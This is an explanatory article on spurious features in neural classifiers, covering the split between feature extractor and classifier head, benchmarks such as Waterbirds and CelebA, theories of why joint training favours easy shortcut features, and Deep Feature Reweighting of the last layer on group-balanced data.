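# Training the feature extractor and the classifier separately to reduce reliance on spurious features

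## Feature extractors, classifier heads and spurious features

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. For example, hospitals leave their own markers in their chest X-rays, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, so a neural network can detect pneumonia accurately from the markers while making little use of the lungs. Its accuracy can then drop sharply at a hospital with different markers. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list other names for this problem: shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. They criticize the research communities behind these names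 for mostly citing their own work.

A network can rely on a spurious feature for two reasons. The feature extractor, which turns the input into an internal description, may have missed the property that matters, or the classifier head, the final layer, may weight a good description badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) pointed out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that earlier work had often blamed the description and retrained the whole network. Training the two parts separately lets researchers find out which one is at fault and sometimes repair it with little compute.

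### The two parts of a classifier

Write the classifier as

f(x) = W·φ(x)

where x is the input, say a photograph. The feature extractor φ comprises all layers up to the last hidden representation, and it turns x into a vector of numbers, the features. The classifier head W is a matrix with one row per class. Multiplying it by the features yields one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. (Most heads also add a constant to each score, which changes nothing below.) Papers also call φ the backbone or the encoder. In ResNet-50, the image network behind many of the experiments in this field, φ(x) has 2,048 entries, so a head for two classes holds just 4,096 weights.

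Freezing a part means holding its weights constant while the other part trains. With φ frozen, each photograph becomes a fixed list of 2,048 numbers that need computing only once. Fitting W is then ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no local minima worse than the global one. Retraining the head means discarding W and fitting a new one to those fixed features, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Replacing the head means setting W to a matrix that did not come from ordinary training, such as a random one, and then training φ to suit it.

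Replacing the head's weights W affects how the extractor φ trains, because the extractor gets its training signal through the head. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the features is Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities and y is the one-hot label, so changing W changes the direction in which training moves the features. In ordinary training W and φ change together, and networks tend to learn the easier feature first, which is often the spurious one.

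Either the feature extractor or the head can cause errors from spurious features, as an example with two features shows. Suppose φ reduces a photograph of a bird to c, which describes the bird, and s, which describes the background, each equal to +1 for the water kind and −1 for the land kind. The head computes w_c·c + w_s·s and predicts a waterbird when the total is positive. With w_c = 1 and w_s = 2, a waterbird standing on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. The head causes this error, since a new head with w_s = 0 would classify every bird correctly using the same features. If φ had kept only s, no head could classify every bird correctly.

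Real cases fall in between, partly because φ also sets the scale of each feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) uses a toy example of this kind, with added noise coordinates and a parameter that stretches s. Once the stretch is large enough, a maximum-margin linear classifier amplifies this imbalance from the extractor and relies on s, even though c is present and more reliable. Logistic regression approaches this classifier on separable data as its regularization vanishes.

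### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, meaning that it determines the label wherever the model is used, and the background is the spurious feature. These roles depend on the task, so when Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the reverse problem, predicting the background, the bird was the spurious feature.

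A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The training counts below come from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). The last column is calculated for a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy from background alone |
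|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four counts in an order that does not match their group names, so check before copying them.)

Average accuracy is each group's accuracy weighted by its share of the data. For the background-only classifier it is 73.0 + 22.0 = 95.0%, even though the classifier uses no information about the bird. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group, min_g Acc_g, which is 0% for this classifier.

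Real networks make some use of the bird, but average accuracy still hides their failures. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a network, chooses W and φ to minimize the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). On test images, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so a model that misclassifies 40% of them loses only about half a point of average accuracy. Training accuracy doesn't reveal these failures either. The same model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which are few enough for a large network to memorize.

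The average accuracy also depends on how common each group is assumed to be. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which provides enough images to measure accuracy on the groups that are rare in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues calculated their average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, the background-only classifier would score 50%.

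Worst-group accuracy for ERM varies widely between papers. On Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-50, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8%, and *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) reports 11.8%. Training length and regularization probably explain part of the spread. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after one epoch (a single pass through the data), its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A method's gain therefore means little unless it is measured against the baseline in the same paper.

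Another recurring benchmark is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether the person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on its worst group.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence, and 76% of the training pairs with one are contradictions. The rarest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. ERM scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

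### Balanced data, group DRO and linear probes

Group-balanced data contains the same number of examples from every group. Half the landbirds stand on water and half the waterbirds on land, so the background on its own no longer predicts the label. Balancing only the classes would not achieve this, because equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds drawn at random from the training set would still match their backgrounds 95% of the time.

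Kirichenko and colleagues balance a dataset by keeping all of the smallest group and cutting the others to its size, which discards data. On the Waterbirds training set, this would leave 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. Training an entire pretrained network on a subset this small works better than one might expect. *Last Layer Re-Training* lists worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds but only 68.9% on MultiNLI for this approach, which it credits to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021).

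The usual comparison method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Sagawa and colleagues trained the extractor and head together to minimize the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Group DRO requires a group label on every training example and stronger regularization than usual (a heavy weight penalty or early stopping). With these labels and stronger regularization, it reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

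A linear probe is a new linear classifier that a researcher fits to frozen features to test what they contain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network, so measuring the features leaves the network unchanged. A probe can also predict something other than the label the network was built to predict, such as the background. Its score on images it was not fitted to estimates how much background information a linear classifier can extract from φ(x), provided that suitable controls rule out other explanations for the score. Fitting a probe is the same operation as retraining the head. Izmailov and colleagues fit one linear classifier to the label, to see how well φ preserves the core feature, and another to the spurious feature.

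### Reliance, recoverability and restorability

A claim that a method has "removed" a spurious correlation can mean quite different things. Let δ be the difference between the feature vectors of an image of a bird pasted onto water and an image of the same bird pasted onto land.

Reliance is how far the model's predictions change with the spurious feature, so it depends on W·δ. Worst-group accuracy measures reliance only indirectly, because a model can also do badly on a small group for lack of examples. A more direct check is to change the background and see how the predictions change. When Kirichenko and colleagues put the test birds on a plain grey background, the worst-group accuracy of an ERM model rose from 73.8% to 93.7%.

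Recoverability is how well a newly fitted probe can predict the spurious feature from the frozen features. It depends on δ and not on W. A probe can detect the differences if they point in a consistent direction from one bird to the next and stand out from the other variation in the features. A spurious feature can easily be recoverable without the model relying on it. With two classes, the head affects the prediction only through the difference between its two rows, which is a single vector in 2,048 dimensions. If δ is at right angles to that vector, it has no effect on the prediction, however large it is, even though a probe can still detect the background.

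A debiased model's reliance on a spurious feature is restorable if a small change after training makes its predictions follow that feature again. Suppose the background component of the features, δ, is almost at right angles to the head's weights, W. The background then shifts the scores too little to flip many predictions, so worst-group accuracy looks fine. Tripling δ without changing W triples that shift, which may be enough to make the predictions follow the background again.

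Lu and Ji run roughly this test. Within each class, they estimate the direction in feature space that separates the two values of the spurious feature, triple each example's component along it, and apply the original head. One of their datasets is SpuCoDogs, where the label is the dog's size and the spurious feature is whether the dog is indoors or outdoors. It has 10,000 small dogs indoors and 10,000 big dogs outdoors, but only 500 small dogs outdoors and 500 big dogs indoors. In the table, "shortcut errors" are the share of dogs in the less common setting for their size that the model assigns to the other size. The figures after amplification combine the starting values with the changes that Lu and Ji report. A-NegGrad+ is their adaptation of a machine unlearning method. Its training objective penalizes features from which a classifier could predict the setting within a class.

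| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Shortcut errors | Worst-group accuracy, amplified | Shortcut errors, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.4% | 65.7% | 2.0% | 97.7% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 12.3% | 74.8% | 8.0% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 70.6% | 26.8% | 34.4% | 61.2% |

Before amplification, group DRO and A-NegGrad+ both relied far less on the setting than ERM did, but the setting's recoverability hardly changed. Linear probes predicted the setting within each class with an average accuracy of 95.2% across the seven methods in the audit, compared with 95.1% for ERM. Lu and Ji don't report a probe score for each method, but the standard deviation between methods was half a percentage point, so none of them, including A-NegGrad+, can have erased much information about the setting.

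After amplification, the worst-group accuracy of A-NegGrad+ falls to within a point of ERM's starting value, and its shortcut errors more than double. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy also falls, by 10.8 points, but its shortcut errors decrease, so amplification lowered its accuracy without bringing the shortcut back.

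## Why joint training favours the easier feature

In joint training, the extractor's error signal, Wᵀ(p − y), passes through the head, so training mostly strengthens the features that the head already weights heavily. Stronger features then produce larger gradients for the head's weights on them. The feature that is easier to learn becomes stronger first and therefore tends to stay stronger, even if it is less reliable.

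### One gradient step with two features

Suppose the two features in the earlier bird example differ in size, so that x = (β_c·y, β_s·a). The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the spurious attribute a is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and the constants β_c and β_s set the size of each feature. Let β_c = 1 and β_s = 2, so the background feature is twice as large as the bird feature. The background is less reliable, because a = y in only 95% of cases, as in Waterbirds.

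The model predicts the sign of w·x, starting from w = (0, 0). Its logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. At w = 0 both classes have probability ½, so each example contributes ½·y·x to the negative gradient. The average of y·a is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which gives

−∇L = ½·(β_c, β_s × 0.9) = ½·(1, 1.8) = (0.5, 0.9)

After one step, the weight on the background is 1.8 times the weight on the bird. The background's size doubles its gradient, and its unreliability reduces that gradient by only 10%.

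Size then counts a second time, because the prediction multiplies each weight by its feature. The margins are proportional to

- 1 + 1.8 × 2 = +4.6 for majority examples (a = y)
- 1 − 1.8 × 2 = −2.6 for minority examples (a = −y)

With a learning rate of 1, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17, but the loss on the minority rises from 0.69 to 1.54. The model now misclassifies every waterbird on land, even though its weight on the bird feature has the correct sign.

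If α is the majority's share of the data, the minority margin after one step is proportional to β_c² − β_s²(2α − 1). With β_s = 2, the margin is negative whenever α is above 62.5%. On group-balanced data, α is 50%, so the background gets no weight.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a matching condition for very wide networks:

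β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Their β is a kernel strength, which corresponds to the square of the feature size above, so the example gives 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 > 1. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small gradient step on example x′ changes the network's output on example x. The proof assumes that the kernel stays constant during training, which holds in the limit of infinite width. It also assumes that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, and that each feature is equally strong in every example. Under these assumptions, there is an initial period in which the majority's expected margin is positive and the minority's is negative. The theorem does not specify how long this period lasts or what happens afterwards.

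At α = 0.95, the background's kernel strength needs to exceed the bird's by only 11% to satisfy the condition. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fed it the bird and the background separately. For landbirds on land, the scores from the background alone converged much faster than those from the bird alone.

### How the extractor and head amplify each other

The model above has no extractor. The simplest model with one is a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·Ux, where the matrix U is the extractor and the vector v is the head. Its effective weight vector is w = Uᵀv. The network can represent the same functions as a single layer, so any difference in what it learns comes from training two parts together.

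Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is the direction in which a single layer would move. With very small steps, the chain rule gives

dU/dt = v·gᵀ  and  dv/dt = U·g

so the head's weights scale the extractor's update, and the extractor's weights scale the head's. The effective weights change at the rate

dw/dt = (dU/dt)ᵀv + Uᵀ(dv/dt) = (|v|²·I + UᵀU)·g

The term |v|²·I comes from updating the extractor and scales g equally in all directions. The term UᵀU comes from updating the head and vanishes if v is held fixed. This second term is largest along the input directions that the extractor already passes on most strongly, so it reinforces what the network has already learned.

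Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived this behaviour for linear networks of any depth. They were interested in faster optimization and did not study spurious features. They proved that adding a regularizer to a single-layer model cannot reproduce the effect. Their formula assumes small steps and balanced layers, meaning UUᵀ = vvᵀ here, which holds approximately when all weights start near zero. The equation then simplifies to

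dw/dt = |w|·(g + ŵ(ŵ·g))

where ŵ is the unit vector along w. The part of the gradient that points along the current weights counts twice.

For example, suppose w points along (1, 1.8), as after the first step above, and the gradient is now g = (1, 0). A single layer would add weight only to the bird. The two-layer network moves in the direction (1.24, 0.42), so it adds about a third of a unit of weight to the background for each unit it adds to the bird, and later gradient steps have to remove this extra background weight.

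The factor |w| also makes growth compound. This matters most when each feature has its own hidden unit, so that w_c = u_c·v_c and w_s = u_s·v_s. With balanced layers and positive weights, each effective weight grows at the rate 2·w·g, which is exponential while g stays constant. If both weights start at 0.001 and the gradient stays at the example's (0.5, 0.9), the background's weight grows 10^1.8 ≈ 63-fold in the time the bird's weight grows tenfold. The ratio of the bird's weight to the background's is then 1 : 6.3, whereas a single layer would have kept it at 1 : 1.8.

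The strength of this effect depends on how the layers are initialized. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced initializations, but nonlinear networks can learn them faster from unbalanced initializations that speed up learning in the earlier layers.

### What makes a feature easy

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Researchers disagree about what "simple" should mean, and each theory below uses a different measure of simplicity.

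Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, describe easier features in terms of size and noise. They model each input as the sum of a core vector, a perpendicular spurious vector and Gaussian noise, and train a two-layer network with squared loss. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, so a feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times its correlation with the label. With the worked example's numbers, the background's contribution is again 3.6 times the bird's.

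A little later in training, noise matters more. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio, R, as the standard deviation of the noise along it divided by its length. For majority examples, they bound the core feature's contribution to the output by √2·R_s/R_c plus small error terms, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is ±1. The bound assumes balanced classes and a minority whose share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. In their experiment on Colored MNIST, where most images of each handwritten digit share a color, the color almost completely determined a small convolutional network's output during the first two epochs.

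Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure a function's simplicity by how long gradient descent takes to learn it. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The label is a core function of one set of entries. A simpler, spurious function of a separate set agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples (λ in the paper). In one version, both functions are parities, meaning products of k entries. A parity is hard to learn because no smaller subset of its entries gives any information about the product.

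At the start of training, the gradient that distinguishes a parity's entries from irrelevant ones shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each extra entry in the product, where n is the length of the input. In the experiments, the spurious parity had degree 4 and the core parity had degree 10. For inputs of length 100, this makes the spurious parity's initial gradient about a million times larger, up to constants. That gradient is also multiplied by 2α − 1, as in the two-feature example, but this hardly matters given the size of the difference.

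Qiu and colleagues' other version uses staircase functions, which take the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. In this version, the network learned the core and spurious functions at the same time, so, contrary to the common view, a network does not always finish learning the shortcut before it starts on the core feature. They argue that staircases resemble real data more closely than parities do, because their loss curves look more like those of real datasets.

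Another explanation links ease of learning to the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel. With squared loss and a constant kernel, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, so a tenfold larger eigenvalue means tenfold faster learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, computed the eigenvalues for a linear network on Gaussian clusters of data and found that directions towards large clusters have large eigenvalues. If most waterbirds form one cluster because they share a background, the network learns the direction towards that cluster first.

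Lim and colleagues also looked for this pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's top eigenvectors than the true labels did. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so they already knew the network tended to predict those labels. The result is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen the shortcuts in advance.

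### Whether the network learns the core feature in the end

A model that learns the shortcut first can still come to rely more on the intended feature. In the noise-free two-feature example, examples from both groups increase the bird's weight at every step, while majority examples increase the background's weight and minority examples decrease it. The bird's contribution to the margin eventually exceeds the background's, and the model then classifies the minority correctly as well.

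The delay can be long, though. Suppose the model has learned to predict as well as possible from the background alone. It assigns 95% probability to the label that matches the background, so its error is 0.05 on majority examples and 0.95 on minority examples. The gradient on the bird's weight is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, down from 0.5 at the start. Each majority example now contributes little to this gradient because the model already classifies it correctly with high confidence.

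Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, 4α(1 − α), for a network in which one part already makes the best possible use of the spurious feature and the rest still outputs roughly zero. At α = 0.95 the factor is 0.19, which matches the calculation above. Their experiments used a two-layer network of 100 neurons that received fresh examples throughout training. Simpler spurious functions delayed learning of the core function more, but even a spurious function almost as complex as the core one slowed it down. The strength of the correlation made little difference to the delay up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose steeply. The network eventually fitted the core function perfectly even at α = 0.99.

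*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result. Its inputs are also lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, which is +1 when they differ, and neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the spurious feature and agrees with the label in most examples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, and an output layer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on fresh data with logistic loss.

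Each neuron has an extractor weight on the spurious entry and an output weight in the head. Their signs may differ at first, but the gradient pushes the spurious weight towards the sign of the output weight, and very soon the two match in every neuron. From then on the spurious weight grows exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of √d. Before they catch up, the network fits the majority examples so well that those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the core weights nearly stop growing.

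The theorem shows that as d grows, accuracy on the majority approaches 100% and accuracy on the minority approaches 0%. This happens within a number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no spurious feature. In one version of the theorem, the number of examples is also nearly the same as would be enough in that case. The proof requires a small starting scale, a wide enough network, large batches and a minority share that shrinks faster than 1/log d.

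That last assumption explains much of the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues, who keep the minority's share fixed throughout training. With a fixed share, the spurious weight in the XOR model stops growing and then shrinks, because the minority examples come to dominate the gradient. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn the core feature at around step 500. They can't yet prove this for a whole network, but they derive a formula for one idealized neuron. The table shows the formula's results for a neuron whose core weight starts at 0.01, alongside the factor from Qiu and colleagues. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

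| Minority share | Core gradient remaining after the network fits the spurious feature | Idealized time until the core weight overtakes the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 11 |
| 5% | 19% | 18 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

The idealized neuron always learns the core feature eventually, however small the minority. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers a limited number of steps and doesn't rule out later learning. In practice, the question is whether a real training run lasts long enough to learn the core feature. The theorem's condition can't be checked for Waterbirds, which has a 5% minority, because the condition describes how the minority share shrinks as d grows and sets no numerical cutoff.

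Longer training also needs enough fresh minority examples. Once a large network has memorized the few waterbirds on land, they supply no more gradient either. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core function led to worse results on datasets of limited size. A small network can also run out of capacity. Under certain conditions, neurons that have specialized in the spurious function receive no gradient towards the core function, so the network may never learn it.

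Noise is a different obstacle because extra training doesn't remove it. Lim and colleagues solved for the weights of a linear network after it has fully converged under squared loss. Features of the larger clusters keep more influence on the output if the examples within each cluster vary, but this effect of cluster size disappears when there is almost no variation.

The two-feature example behaves in the same way. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to both features and minimize the squared loss exactly, the weights on bird and background are proportional to (0.76 + σ², 1.8σ²). Without noise, the background gets no weight. Once σ² exceeds about 0.29, the average minority example has a negative margin, and as the noise increases further, the weights approach 1 : 1.8, the ratio given by the first gradient step. The background is still useful because it helps correct for noise in the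 bird feature, which lowers the average loss. Ye, Zou and Zhang designed their method Freeze then Train for data in which the core feature is noisier than the spurious one.

The tendency of cross-entropy training to maximize margins, an older explanation for shortcut learning, can't be the only cause. Lim and colleagues show that penalizing large outputs leaves the relative weights unchanged under squared loss. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves the weights towards the squared-loss solution, which still favours the shortcut.

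The optimizer also affects how much a network relies on the spurious feature. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network trained with SGD on the staircase data relied heavily on the spurious function. Training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, gave higher test accuracy and features that contained more of the core function and less of the spurious one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that step size has a similar effect. On Colored MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1, large gradient updates repeatedly reset individual neurons' growing use of color, presumably because of errors on minority examples. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' assumption that neurons stay stable once they have learned the spurious feature.

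The spurious feature usually remains even after the network learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues analyze a network whose margin is γ_c + γ_s on majority examples and γ_c − γ_s on minority examples. While γ_c is zero, the best value of γ_s is log(α/(1 − α)), or 2.94 at α = 0.95. Setting the derivative of their loss to zero shows that, as γ_c grows without limit, this optimum tends to ½·log(α/(1 − α)), or 1.47, rather than to zero as they write. The spurious part therefore keeps half its original size, though it shrinks relative to the whole margin, which strengthens their case that it persists. In their parity experiments, the spurious function remained in the features at high correlations and faded only at low ones, around α = 0.6.

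Qiu et al. and LaBonte and Muthukumar both found that networks that had learned both features stored them in largely separate sets of neurons. In such a network, a new head can reduce the weights on the spurious feature's neurons without changing the extractor.

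## Retraining the classifier head on balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) reuses the feature extractor from an ordinary training run and fits a new classifier head to data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. Without changing the extractor's weights, Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to raise an ERM model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, above the 91.4% that Group DRO had reached.

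### The algorithm

DFR needs a small set of examples with group labels, preferably ones that the extractor has not seen. The steps are:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, ignoring the groups.
2. Discard the head. Pass each group-labelled example through the extractor once, save its features, and rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Build a group-balanced set by cutting every group at random to the size of the smallest.
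4. Fit a new head to this set by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, step 4 minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y_i(w·z_i + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

where z_i is the rescaled feature vector of example i, b is a constant, n is the size of the balanced set and λ is the strength of the penalty. When the balanced data come from the validation set, λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads to one half of the validation set with seven different penalty strengths, picked the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the head on all of it.

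The ℓ1 penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. With more features than examples, many heads can classify every example correctly, and some do so through chance patterns. The penalty limits this overfitting by setting many weights to exactly zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging over several random draws also helps, because each draw discards most of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%.

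### The two-feature example on balanced data

In the two-feature example (β_c = 1 for the bird, β_s = 2 for the background), the first gradient step on the original data gave the weights (0.5, 0.9). In group-balanced data, a is independent of y, so the average of y·a is 0 and

−∇L = ½·(β_c, β_s × 0) = (0.5, 0)

Later steps keep the background's weight at zero. While it is zero, every example has the same margin, so the examples with a = y raise that weight by exactly as much as the examples with a = −y lower it. Noise gave the background a nonzero weight on the original data, but it doesn't on balanced data, where the background is uncorrelated with the label and its best weight under squared loss is zero at any noise level.

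Gradient descent can start from the old head's weights instead of from scratch. With the old weights (0.5, 0.9), the margin is 2.3 on examples with a = y and −1.3 on examples with a = −y. The misclassified examples now make up half of the data and dominate the gradient. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (0.94, 0.21) and raises the margin on waterbirds on land from −1.3 to 0.53. Delzer and Bender describe DFR this way, as fine-tuning the last layer for a few epochs.

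A real network trained on Waterbirds resembled the example in that its head added contributions that the extractor had computed almost separately. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the network each bird without its background and each background without its bird, the two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete image. A new head could therefore change one contribution without changing the other.

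### Balanced data from the training set or the validation set

Kirichenko and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining the balanced data. In the first, they took it from the validation set, which they had not used to train the extractor. In the second, they took it from the training set, which they had used. In the third, they also took it from the training set, but trained the extractor without the minority groups so that the balanced data would include some images not used in that training.

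The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR, training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| DFR, training data, extractor trained without minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
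| DFR, validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Reusing the training set gives the weakest DFR results on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it ties with the version that withholds the minority groups from the extractor. The likely reason is memorization. During ERM, the extractor learns to place the few waterbirds on land in the training set on the correct side of the boundary. Their features then differ from those of new waterbirds on land, so a head fitted to them learns from features that won't occur at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation and found this shift in the minority groups. It disappeared when the extractor had not been trained on those groups.

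On CelebA, removing the 1,387 blond men from the extractor's training data and saving them for the head raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%, contrary to the usual advice to use all the data. Their absence evidently did little harm to the extractor's features. With the extractor's original head, worst-group accuracy was only 21.7%, so nearly all the improvement to 89.0% came from reweighting features that the extractor already had.

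The gains in worst-group accuracy come with lower average accuracy. With validation data, the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Some loss is unavoidable because these averages weight the groups by their share of the training set, where the spurious feature helps. On MultiNLI the average hardly changed, but DFR also gained less there and stayed three points behind group DRO.

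### Earlier work on long-tailed data

Researchers had already retrained heads separately for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), by Kang, Xie and colleagues, introduced two ways to do this. Learnable weight scaling keeps the old head and multiplies each class's row of weights by one learned number. Classifier retraining fits a new head to the training set, sampling each class with equal probability.

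Neither weight scaling nor class-balanced retraining is designed for spurious features. In the two-feature example, weight scaling multiplies the bird's weight and the background's weight for a class by the same number. If the two classes have opposite rows, as they do in a symmetric problem, every positive scaling leaves the ratio at 1 : 1.8 and the decision boundary unchanged. Class-balanced retraining can change the ratio, but balancing only the classes gives no reason to expect a change, because the background still predicts the class.

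Kirichenko and colleagues tested both methods and intermediate steps towards DFR. "Sampling" means drawing examples repeatedly so that each class or group is equally likely, and "subsampling" means discarding examples until the groups are the same size.

| Head | Balanced by | Data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight scaling | Class, sampling | Training | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Classifier retraining | Class, sampling | Training | 74.5% | 52.9% |
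| Retrained head | Group, sampling | Training | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Retrained head | Group, sampling | Validation | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| DFR | Group, subsampling | Training | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR | Group, subsampling | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Switching from class balance to group balance gained only two or three points on its own. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute much of the remaining improvement to subsampling. If the groups are balanced by sampling instead, the head sees the same few minority examples repeatedly while the larger groups keep all their variety, so it can fit the minority examples individually. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the DFR rows also use the ℓ1 penalty and the averaging, and the other rows come from ten epochs of stochastic gradient descent.

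### How much of the network to retrain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether retraining more of the network on the balanced validation sets would help further, reinitializing progressively more layers.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

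Comparing the top and bottom rows overstates the advantage of retraining only the last layer. The ResNet-50 in the bottom row starts from random weights and trains on only a few hundred photographs, while the extractor in the top row was pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In a fairer comparison, fine-tuning the whole network from ImageNet weights on the same balanced data reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR. This network still trained on far fewer images of birds and faces than DFR's did, because it did not use the ordinary training set.

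DFR also depends on where the features come from. The next table varies the extractor and always fits the head to balanced validation data.

| Extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task's training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Task's training set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
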